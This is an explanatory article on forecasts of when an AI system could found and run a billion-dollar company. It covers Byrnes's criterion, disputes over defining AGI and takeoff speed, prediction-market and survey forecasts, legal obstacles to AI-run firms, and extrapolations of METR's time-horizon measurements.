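# When could an AI system run a billion-dollar business? The forecasts, and the dispute between fast and slow views

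## What would count as an AI running a billion-dollar business?

Byrnes's criterion is a test of general intelligence in a machine. To pass it, an AI or a group of AIs must write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, without human intervention. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave this as an example of something that AI systems in June 2025 came nowhere near doing, in *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how superhuman AI might arrive. Forecasters, AI companies and their critics disagree about when machines will do this or reach one of several similar but easier goals, and about how quickly the world would change afterwards.

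Byrnes explained the gap by imagining people with the limits of 2025's AIs. Such people could manage narrow parts of founding and running a company, but some non-human intelligence (he suggested angels) would have to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the larger project on course. Real people have built companies and gone to the Moon without such help, so he reasoned that a machine with general intelligence would not need help from people.

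### The vocabulary

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models (LLMs), which engineers train first to predict text and then by further methods. Here, as in Byrnes's usage, "LLM" also covers models that handle images and the tools and software that developers build around a model. An AI agent is an LLM that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser or a payment account, and uses the result to choose the next step. An LLM would have to work as an agent to run a company.

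LLMs acquire their abilities in two main ways. In imitation learning, a model learns by predicting or copying what people wrote or did. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries things and receives a reward for success. How much each contributes is disputed, and in a later essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes still attributed most of LLMs' abilities to imitation. Human employees also retain what they learn on the job from month to month. In AI, this lasting learning from experience at work is called continual learning. LLMs are one paradigm, or basic way of building AI. Byrnes expects that they will never meet his criterion, but that a new paradigm with a different learning algorithm eventually will.

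Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that there is no agreed test for whether a given system qualifies, so a forecast of AGI is of little use without the forecaster's definition. Byrnes sees the essence of AGI as the ability to work out what one does not yet know, rather than already knowing a great deal. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

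### Four milestones that are easy to confuse

Several technology executives have predicted a one-person billion-dollar company, meaning one valued at $1 billion with a single human worker. A private company's valuation is the share price in its latest funding round times the number of shares. A judge could check the valuation in the investment documents and the number of workers in the payroll, but would learn little about the AI from either. The one human may make every important decision, and contractors or outside suppliers can do the work of staff without being on the payroll. A company's valuation also tends to exceed its yearly sales. If investors pay twenty times yearly sales, a company worth $1 billion sells $50 million a year, a twentieth of the revenue in Byrnes's criterion.

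A large company could also put an AI in its top job. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024), in *When will the first company with a market cap above the given...*, asked when a company would be "openly run by an AI CEO", with separate dates for companies worth $1 billion and $1 trillion. Both conditions are easy to check, because an open appointment is public and so is market cap, the value of all of a company's shares at the current stock price. But having an AI chief executive doesn't limit how much humans can help. An established company with fifty thousand employees could meet the test if its board voted to appoint one. The board might do so for publicity and leave the real decisions to human executives, so a careful judge would want to know whose view prevailed when they and the AI disagreed.

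Suppose instead that AIs do the daily work of a company, from pricing to purchasing to customer complaints, while people own it, set its aims and can overrule or stop the AIs. The test is then whether the operation works, so the natural measure is yearly revenue or profit, taken from audited accounts. For measuring human help, *AGI considered harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a usable standard for single jobs: an AI should fully replace a skilled worker such as a journalist or a paralegal "with only the same level of input and supervision" that a person in the role would require. Applied to a whole company, that standard would allow people to do about what a board does with a human chief executive, which is to set a budget, hold some meetings and veto large commitments. A judge would search the logs for every time people did more.

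Byrnes's criterion removes the supervisors. The AI must build the business from scratch with no human help, and the measure is revenue. Revenue counts sales without subtracting costs, so anyone with enough capital can raise it by selling at a loss. A judge would therefore need to consider how much money the AI started with and whether the business could cover its costs. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a short FAQ by Byrnes, gives an earlier version of the idea, in which a human gives the AI seed capital and asks it to found a company, and the AI does so as skilfully as the best human chief executive who works only remotely. His 2025 wording doesn't say where the money comes from.

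It also leaves open whether the AI may hire people. The comparison with angels suggests that it may, because the angels assign tasks and rescue the project, and a warehouse worker whom the AI recruits and directs does neither. By the same reasoning, a person could sign a form because the law requires a human signature, provided that the person decides nothing. Engineers are a harder case. In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes considered an AI that has to run a restaurant. He expected researchers who think in terms of LLMs to gather emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or to build a simulated restaurant for the AI to train in, and he remarked that no human restaurant owner has ever needed either. If a laboratory's staff did this each time an AI-run company entered a new line of business, they would be filling the role of the angels.

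Financial records cannot settle questions like these. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of questions for forecasters, refers similar cases to a "resolution council", a panel willing to put in the effort to reach a subjective verdict. Byrnes's criterion would need such a panel, with access to every message between the AI and the people around it.

The panel would also have to ask how many companies the AI had founded. In the 2024 FAQ, millions of copies work in parallel at ten cents an hour each. If each attempt had one chance in 100,000 of reaching $1 billion a year, a million independent attempts would produce ten successes on average, and almost certainly at least one. Each success would meet the criterion as written, though it might be mostly due to luck. A fair report of a pass should therefore include the success rate, or at least the number of failures.

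### The objection that almost no human could pass

One commenter on Byrnes's essay called the standard insane because it would imply that almost no humans have general intelligence. Very few people can build a billion-dollar business, and they take years to do it. The commenter suggested that an AI that could build such businesses on demand might already be a weak form of ASI.

The same writer made the case at length in *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* (2025), arguing that human ability varies enormously and that much of what Einstein could do is beyond nearly everyone. When AGI is defined as a machine that can do "anything a human can do", the standard therefore shifts unintentionally from the typical person to the genius. Commentators then describe AI as far from human level by a standard that hardly any human meets. The writer proposed four levels instead. "Baby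 AGI" solves new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack long-term memory or the ability to learn on the job. "Strong AGI" does everything that an average person can do on a computer, and a system equal to the best humans already counts as ASI. The writer feared that with the bar at genius, people can keep saying that AGI has not arrived and miss how fast the machines are improving. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by a large group of academic and independent researchers, sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is closer to this writer's standard than to Byrnes's.

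Byrnes replied to the commenter that he had meant the company as an example of what AI could not yet do, not as his definition of AGI. He thought that many people who work on LLMs look at Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, and cannot imagine what AI would still be unable to do once it could answer them all. He had picked a task at which AI obviously fails in order to jolt them. The commenter accepted the point about exams but still objected that, while everyone can figure out new things to some extent, Byrnes had described a stronger ability than most people have.

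Byrnes gives a better answer in the essay itself, observing that groups of humans create billion-dollar companies from scratch without divine help, while groups of LLMs do not do so without human help. No founder handles such a company's sales, accounts and engineering alone, so it would be odd to require a single copy of an AI to do so. A fair test would allow a team of AIs as large as the job requires.

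This answers only part of the objection, because most groups of humans would fail too. A thousand people chosen at random, given some capital and ten years, would be very unlikely to build a company with $1 billion in sales. Human groups do show that human minds can do it, given many attempts and some way for the ablest to end up in charge. That is enough for Byrnes, who wants to establish that some learning algorithm can do the work and that the LLMs of 2025 could not. But the test is still a poor definition of AGI, because a machine could fail it and still do most office jobs.

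Another reader, replying to the objector's essay, defended the high bar by appealing to how people understand the term "AGI". They have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, and they picture a machine that can do what most humans cannot. That is a reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't make a founder's talent part of *general* intelligence. The objector has the stronger argument about the term, though Byrnes is more persuasive about how much exam questions leave out.

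They leave out long, open-ended work in which no one sets the tasks. In an exam, someone has already chosen the questions and knows what a right answer looks like. A founder has to find the questions, such as what to sell, whom to trust, which of many problems to deal with this week and when to abandon a plan that looked good a year ago. Early mistakes stay in the business and grow. Researchers track part of this ability with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But these tasks still begin with instructions that a person wrote, and they are tiny compared with running a company. One person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a firm that employs a thousand people for five years uses ten million hours of work. Much of that work can be split into separate pieces and done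 in parallel, so the total overstates the difficulty of any one piece, but someone must still coordinate the pieces for all five years.

The criterion has three limitations. First, failing it does not show why an AI failed. One commenter compared the complaint that LLMs cannot build billion-dollar companies to complaining that Elon Musk could not build one at age five, when he lacked accumulated knowledge rather than a new kind of brain. Second, AI could bring drastic change without meeting the criterion. Another commenter argued that an AI with the abilities of a great AI researcher would be enough to produce ASI, whether or not it could run a business. Third, because companies take years to grow, an AI would have the ability well before it publicly met the criterion.

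### Two meanings of "fast"

A "fast" forecast may mean that AI will reach a given ability soon, or that it will improve quickly once it does. A timeline is a forecast of when a capability will arrive. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to ASI, and a short takeoff is one that takes little time, whenever it starts.

One scale can't capture Byrnes's forecast, because he expects a late start and an extremely fast takeoff. In 2025 he estimated that the new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which is late by the standards of many people who work on LLMs. He expects the new kind of AI to become ASI at most two years after it still seems irrelevant to AGI, and perhaps almost immediately, with only 0 to 30 person-years of research after it first does something impressive. He measures from before this AI reaches human level, so his takeoff is even shorter by the usual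 definition.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the world also changes radically within months, but the change starts early and comes from LLMs. The takeoff is short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Byrnes thinks this could happen, but that his own forecast does not depend on it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues for a smooth takeoff, which he defines in terms economists could check: world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to Byrnes at length under the essay, expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He argues that people will build weak and expensive versions of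 any new paradigm before good ones, and will combine them with LLMs.

| | Early arrival (before about 2030) | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Short takeoff** | Kokotajlo and colleagues in *AI 2027*: months | Byrnes: arrival probably between 2030 and 2050, then two years at most |
| **Long takeoff** | Greenblatt, tentatively: six months to a few years | Christiano, tentatively: rapid growth over several years before the fastest phase |

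The bottom row is tentative because Christiano and Greenblatt were arguing about pace rather than dates. Christiano's test could be met in the 2020s or the 2050s. Greenblatt gave some of his odds on the assumption that AGI comes before 2035, but that assumption is not a forecast. His range also overlaps with Byrnes's two years, so the two rows are not clearly separate.

What an observer could infer from an AI-run company depends on the choice of row. In a long takeoff, people should see AIs pass the easier milestones first, taking over more of the work of real firms for years before anything superhuman exists. Byrnes expects that developers will probably never use the new kind of AI commercially before it becomes ASI. On his view, there may be no period in which a human-level AI builds a company up to $1 billion a year, so the absence of such companies would not be a sign that ASI was far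 off.

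## When do forecasters expect an AI-run company of that size?

Nobody appears to have collected forecasts of Byrnes's criterion. People on forecasting sites have predicted easier or different milestones, such as the first AI chief executive, usually with only a few dozen participants. Much larger groups have predicted when AI will match people at work in general, but those forecasts help only if we also know how long such a company would take to appear once an AI could build it.

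### Companies with one worker, or an AI in charge

The most direct forecast comes from will_aldred's Metaculus question about the first company "openly run by an AI CEO". In September 2025, the median answer was August 2050 for a company worth more than $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth more than $1 trillion. The later date for a trillion-dollar company makes sense because thousands of companies are worth $1 billion and very few are worth $1 trillion, so far fewer boards could appoint an AI CEO at that size.

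Only 18 people had answered, and the date had changed a lot. The forecast on will_aldred's question was January 2082 in September 2024, July 2057 about three months later, and August 2053 in July 2025. Metaculus displayed those earlier dates without the company size they referred to, so some of the change may come from a switch between thresholds. Still, a 24-year drop in a single autumn is hard to explain by news about AI. The forecasters were also very unsure. Around December 2024, the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 2034 to 2091, with a 21% chance of a date after 2100.

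If the 18 forecasters were a random sample of a larger group of informed people, which is a generous assumption, the order of their answers alone would give about 97% confidence that the group's median lies between the fifth-earliest and fourteenth-earliest answers. Those two answers could easily be decades apart, since one person may say 2030 and another 2090. The forecast is therefore some evidence that interested people did not think an AI chief executive was imminent, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 2040 from 2060.

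One-person companies have drawn slightly more interest. In Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025), 60 forecasters put the chance of this before 2030 at 6% in the autumn of 2025. On Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?*, where people bet play money, about 39 traders put the chance at 37% in April 2025. The ten extra years explain part of the difference. But the Manifold market's rules are much stricter than its title suggests. The company must trade on the New York Stock Exchange, must never have hired anyone full-time except its founder, and must not have outsourced any core activity. The exchange also requires listed companies to have an audit committee of at least three independent directors, so the founder could not be the only person on the board. Most traders probably bet on the title, since 37% is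 far too high a chance under these rules.

One trader asked what would happen if a company had no people on its payroll at all, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Another replied that an AI might build and run such a company for a human owner, who wouldn't matter because the market was about payroll. The rules don't settle the case. To close one loophole, the creator of Manifold's *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion* promised to disqualify any company that uses contractors as substitutes for employees. By June 2026, that market had attracted about two traders. One commenter there nominated Polsia, which has a solo founder and had reportedly raised money at a valuation of $250 million.

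### AIs that earn money alone

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft's AI work, proposed a smaller goal that tests the AI more directly than a company's valuation can. Fortune (2023) describes his "modern Turing test", in which an AI receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. This is close to Byrnes's criterion, with a target a thousandth of the size. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports that Suleyman predicted at the time that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. In January 2026 he still called the test the next big milestone to watch for, according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

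In *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”*, Spirit59 asked Metaculus forecasters whether an AI would do this by January 1, 2030, making the money on a retail web platform within a few months. In September 2024, 57 forecasters put the probability at 13%. Metaculus showed 17.8% in July 2025, with a range from 8% to 61%, and by June 2026 the forecast had fallen to 8%, with 79 forecasters.

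The odds fell even though AI agents improved so much. Part of the reason must be the fixed deadline, since every year without a success leaves less time for one. The 21 newcomers may also have been more sceptical than earlier forecasters. Metaculus lists the legal environment and doubts about whether the business would be viable among the factors that lower the odds. Those doubts have little to do with AI, because very few human shopkeepers multiply their money by ten in a few months. A forecaster could therefore think that AI will soon run an online shop well and still put the odds at 8%.

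Suleyman's 2026 wording is looser. He asked whether an agent can "legally turn" $100,000 into $1 million, so legal trading would count. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. If the claim is true, the AI multiplied its money more than 50,000 times, while Suleyman's test requires a tenfold gain. But success at trading is weak evidence that an AI could build a company, because a trader has no suppliers to manage or customers to keep, and its winnings can't exceed what other people are willing to bet against it.

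Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* required the AI to start with at most $100 and an instruction as vague as "go and earn money". It excluded trading, gambling and any scheme in which someone deploys many agents and a few get lucky. The AI could hire people, and a human could sign a contract where the law required it. Judging Byrnes's criterion fairly would require nearly the same rules, applied to a sum 100,000 times larger. In December 2025, just before the deadline, about 52 traders put the chance at 11%.

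### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of AGI draw on more people and more careful methods, though each group has forecast something different. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters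 also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80% chance. On that assumption, they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 50%, so the overall chance by then is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The experts' unconditional median is therefore somewhere near 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

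An AI that met this definition would probably come close to meeting Byrnes's criterion, but might not meet it. It would beat nine in ten chief executives at 90% of their tasks. However, nine in ten chief executives never build a billion-dollar business from nothing, and the remaining 10% of tasks might include the decisions on which the company's survival depends. The same system would also beat nine in ten engineers, lawyers and salespeople, and its owners could run as many copies as they could afford. A company made up entirely of people at that level would have a far better chance than most start-ups.

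AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, reports earlier dates using a definition that is stricter in some respects. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042. They answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed answers from 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

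In the same survey, the researchers gave 2098 as the 50% date for when every occupation could be automated. Taken literally, this conflicts with their answer about tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation. AI Impacts says that differences in definition and phrasing may contribute to the 56-year gap, but does not claim to know the cause. One plausible reason is that "occupation" makes people imagine employers actually dismissing the last surgeon or judge, while "task" makes them imagine a laboratory demonstration. A question about an AI running a company is also likely to make people imagine actual adoption, so forecasters may give later dates for it than for tasks, even if their views of the technology are the same.

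In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition as too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. Robotics lags behind, so AI could be able to do remote office work before it can assemble the car. But the definition doesn't require pursuing goals over long periods, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs, let alone found a company. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

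Forecasts are even earlier under a looser definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. More than half thought that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, so its percentages are imprecise. But hardly anyone would say that AI already meets Byrnes's criterion, so the poll does show how widely definitions of AGI can differ.

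The earliest dates are for AI that can do research, a narrower ability than running a company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is, roughly, AI so capable that an AI company would rather rely on it alone for research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of this in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does much less in real work inside OpenAI and Google than such forecasts imply. Even a correct forecast would not establish when AI could run a company, which has to win customers as a research laboratory does not.

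| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| will_aldred | An AI openly runs a company worth over $1 billion | 18 forecasters, September 2025 | August 2050 |
| will_aldred | The same, for a company worth over $1 trillion | 18 forecasters, September 2025 | June 2065 |
| Metaculus | A company with one employee reaches a $1 billion valuation before 2030 | 60 forecasters, autumn 2025 | 6% |
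| Manifold | A one-person company worth $1 billion trades on the New York Stock Exchange before 2040 | About 39 traders, April 2025 | 37% |
| Metaculus | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million in online retail before 2030 | 79 forecasters, June 2026 | 8% |
| Manifold | An AI alone earns over $10,000 from $100, without trading, by 2026 | About 52 traders, December 2025 | 11% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
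| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated | Researchers in the same survey | 2098 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a long Turing test, exams, coding problems and a robotics task | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
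| Cybernews, in Playtech | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 22.3% say it exists; middle answer three to five years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human researchers at an AI company | The team itself, November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

### From ability to company

The forecast date for an AI chief executive, August 2050, is in the same year as the expert panel's date for AGI but 18 years after the Metaculus date for general AI. So whether AI-run companies seem to lag far behind AI ability depends on which forecast of ability one believes. Some delay is certain, and we can estimate its likely length from what a company needs.

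Jerry Davis, a professor of management, notes that Sam Altman and other chief executives are confident that a one-person billion-dollar company is near, and he doubts that even the one person is necessary. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) writes that a new enterprise typically needs capital, labour, supplies, distribution and a legal entity, and that governments largely set the rules for obtaining each of them.

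The legal entity looks like the most awkward of these for an AI. Delaware, where most big American companies incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, so an AI founder would have to find at least one. Byrnes's criterion may allow a human who only signs, but directors have a legal duty to use their own judgement, and one who approves everything the AI proposes risks being sued. The same difficulty arises in *A Fortune 500 company names an AI model as CEO*, a deliberately far-fetched scenario from the investment bank Saxo, in which the board gives the AI authority to sign and keeps a "human CEO-of-record" in the legal filings.

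A limited liability company (LLC) gives its founders more freedom, because they can write most of its internal rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form an LLC, bind it to follow an algorithm's decisions and then withdraw as its last member, leaving software in control of a legal person. Scholars dispute whether this would work, since the model statute behind many state laws dissolves an LLC that goes 90 days without a member. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar quoted by Davis, thinks an algorithm in control of an entity could in effect exercise the entity's rights, including those to own property and make contracts. LoPucki also thinks governments could hardly prevent this. American states compete for incorporation fees, which supply about a quarter of Delaware's budget, and a company can easily move to a more permissive state. Davis is more hopeful about regulation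 and suggests legislators could bar non-human owners by requiring companies to disclose who owns and directs them.

Current law would barely delay a private AI-run business, as long as a human agreed to serve in name only. If legislators adopt Davis's suggestion, the law could stop such businesses altogether. Forecasters who expect a political reaction against AI have good reason to predict that an AI will become a chief executive only decades after it is able to do the job.

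An AI without a body could still get physical work done by hiring people. Davis points to DoorDash, a delivery company with 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 drivers per employee. On such platforms, software already hires, evaluates, pays and dismisses workers. Capital and permission could take longer to get than labour. Investors will want to know whom they can sue, and an insurer or a bank needs a regulator's approval before it can serve customers. An AI trying to start quickly would avoid such industries and sell software, or goods that someone else makes. It could then open within days, though it would still have to persuade strangers to buy from a company with no history.

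Competition could be a bigger difficulty. If an AI can rent everything it needs, so can every other copy of that AI. A thousand equally capable AI companies that entered a market at once and equally split its $100 billion in yearly sales would each sell $100 million a year, a tenth of Byrnes's figure. They would also undercut one another until prices barely covered costs. Existing companies could use the same AI and would already have the customers. Newly founded billion-dollar AI businesses might therefore stay rare even if many AIs could run one. An AI would have the best chance if it stayed clearly ahead of its rivals for a few years, or if its developer kept it for its own use.

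Even fast-growing companies have taken years to reach $1 billion in annual revenue. Amazon, founded in 1994, first passed that mark in 1999, and Google, founded in 1998, did so in 2003. Groupon, one of the fastest on record, opened in late 2008 and reported revenue of about $1.6 billion for 2011, at a loss. Products inside an existing company can grow faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at over $2.5 billion about a year after its release. Annualized revenue projects the current rate of sales over a full year. Claude Code also had an established company behind it, so Amazon, Google and Groupon are closer parallels for a business that an AI starts from scratch.

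If the ability arrives in 2050, the expert panel's conditional median, and a year passes before anyone lets an AI found a company without supervision, the company would have its first billion-dollar year in 2054 at Groupon's pace, or in 2056 at the pace of Amazon or Google. If the ability arrives in October 2032, the Metaculus date for general AI, the same assumptions give a date between late 2036 and late 2038. Failed attempts would add some years, though many AIs could try at once.

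Growth and a cautious start thus account for four to six years, far less than the 18 years between the two Metaculus forecasts. They don't apply to the later forecast, because an existing company could appoint an AI chief executive without growing, so something else must explain the gap. Boards may be slow to trust an AI, the law may forbid the appointment, or a system that passes exams and assembles a model car may be unable to run a company. It may also be that 18 people happened to give late answers.

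## When do forecasters expect AI to do work that takes people months?

Running a company means pursuing one aim for years, whereas the best-known measurements of AI agents concern tasks that take people minutes or hours. Forecasters extrapolate to longer tasks by taking the length of task that agents can complete now, estimating how quickly that length doubles, and counting the doublings left before it reaches a month or a year. If the length doubles every four months, AI should complete month-long software tasks between mid-2027 and early 2028, depending on how reliable it has to be. If it doubles every seven months, the range shifts to between spring 2028 and summer 2029. The implications for companies are much less clear.

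### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do without help, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists with about five years of experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work quickly. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finished a task in one, two and four hours, METR would count it as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

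An AI agent then attempts every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts per task for the original measurements, and METR now makes six. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success *p* falls as the task length *t* rises:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × ln(*T* / *t*)

Here *T* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and *β* determines how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is always shorter. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

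METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In spring 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% and about 3.1 hours at 80%.

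METR's original paper put the doubling time at about seven months for the period since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) said it might have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. On those estimates, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. Over three years, a horizon grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and 512-fold if it doubles every four.

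Forecasters can easily choose too slow a rate, as Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent trend was faster, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and by early March, with ten months of the year left, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

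### Why the newest figures are the least certain

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. According to Lee, David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how severe the noise in these estimates is. METR now warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it gives only a minimum for Mythos Preview.

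The human timings are uncertain too. METR treats each task's length as exact, even when it is based on a couple of attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and if the timings were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR's figures show.

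### Extrapolating to a month and a year

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year about 2,000. The horizon must grow 10.4-fold to get from 16 hours to 167, which takes 3.4 doublings. The table gives the results for both targets, both success rates and both usual doubling times, with dates counted from April 2026.

| Horizon in spring 2026 | Target | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
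|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | A work-month | 3.4 | 14 months: June 2027 | 24 months: April 2028 |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | A work-year | 7.0 | 28 months: August 2028 | 49 months: May 2030 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | A work-month | 5.8 | 23 months: March 2028 | 40 months: August 2029 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | A work-year | 9.3 | 37 months: May 2029 | 65 months: September 2031 |

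The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If today's horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates move by 1.2 doublings, which is five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. Naam reads METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview as four hours, which would bring the lower two rows forward by one to three months. Switching between the faster and slower rates moves the work-year at 50% success by 21 months. At METR's fastest estimate of the doubling time, 89 days, AI would reach the work-month in early 2027 and the work-year around the end of that year.

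All of this assumes the doubling time stays constant. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and it says on its tracker that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth could speed up if AI helps to build its successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI accounting for most of the speedup by October 2026. Growth could also slow if part of the recent gain came from a rapid rise in spending on RL, because that spending can't keep rising as fast once it takes up most of the training budget.

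### What a 16-hour horizon implies for a year of work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main problem with such systems has always been reliability, and that METR's existing tasks would still be hard enough if it required 95% success. He adds that a two-day task is short compared with the months-long or years-long projects that software engineers may oversee.

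The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model that shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every hour of a task. To succeed, it has to get through every hour, so its hourly chances multiply:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then have about a 4.2% chance of ruining its work in any given hour. It would complete half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and about one in 1,400 tasks that take a work-month. A work-year is 2,000 hours, or 125 times the agent's horizon, so its chance of success would be one-half to the 125th power, about 2 in 10^38, which is effectively zero. For a 50% chance of finishing a work-year, the hourly risk would have to be about 125 times smaller. For a 99% chance, the agent's 50% horizon would have to be about 138,000 hours, or 69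 work-years. That is 13 doublings from 16 hours, so raising the chance of success from 50% to 99% adds six doublings to the seven in the table.

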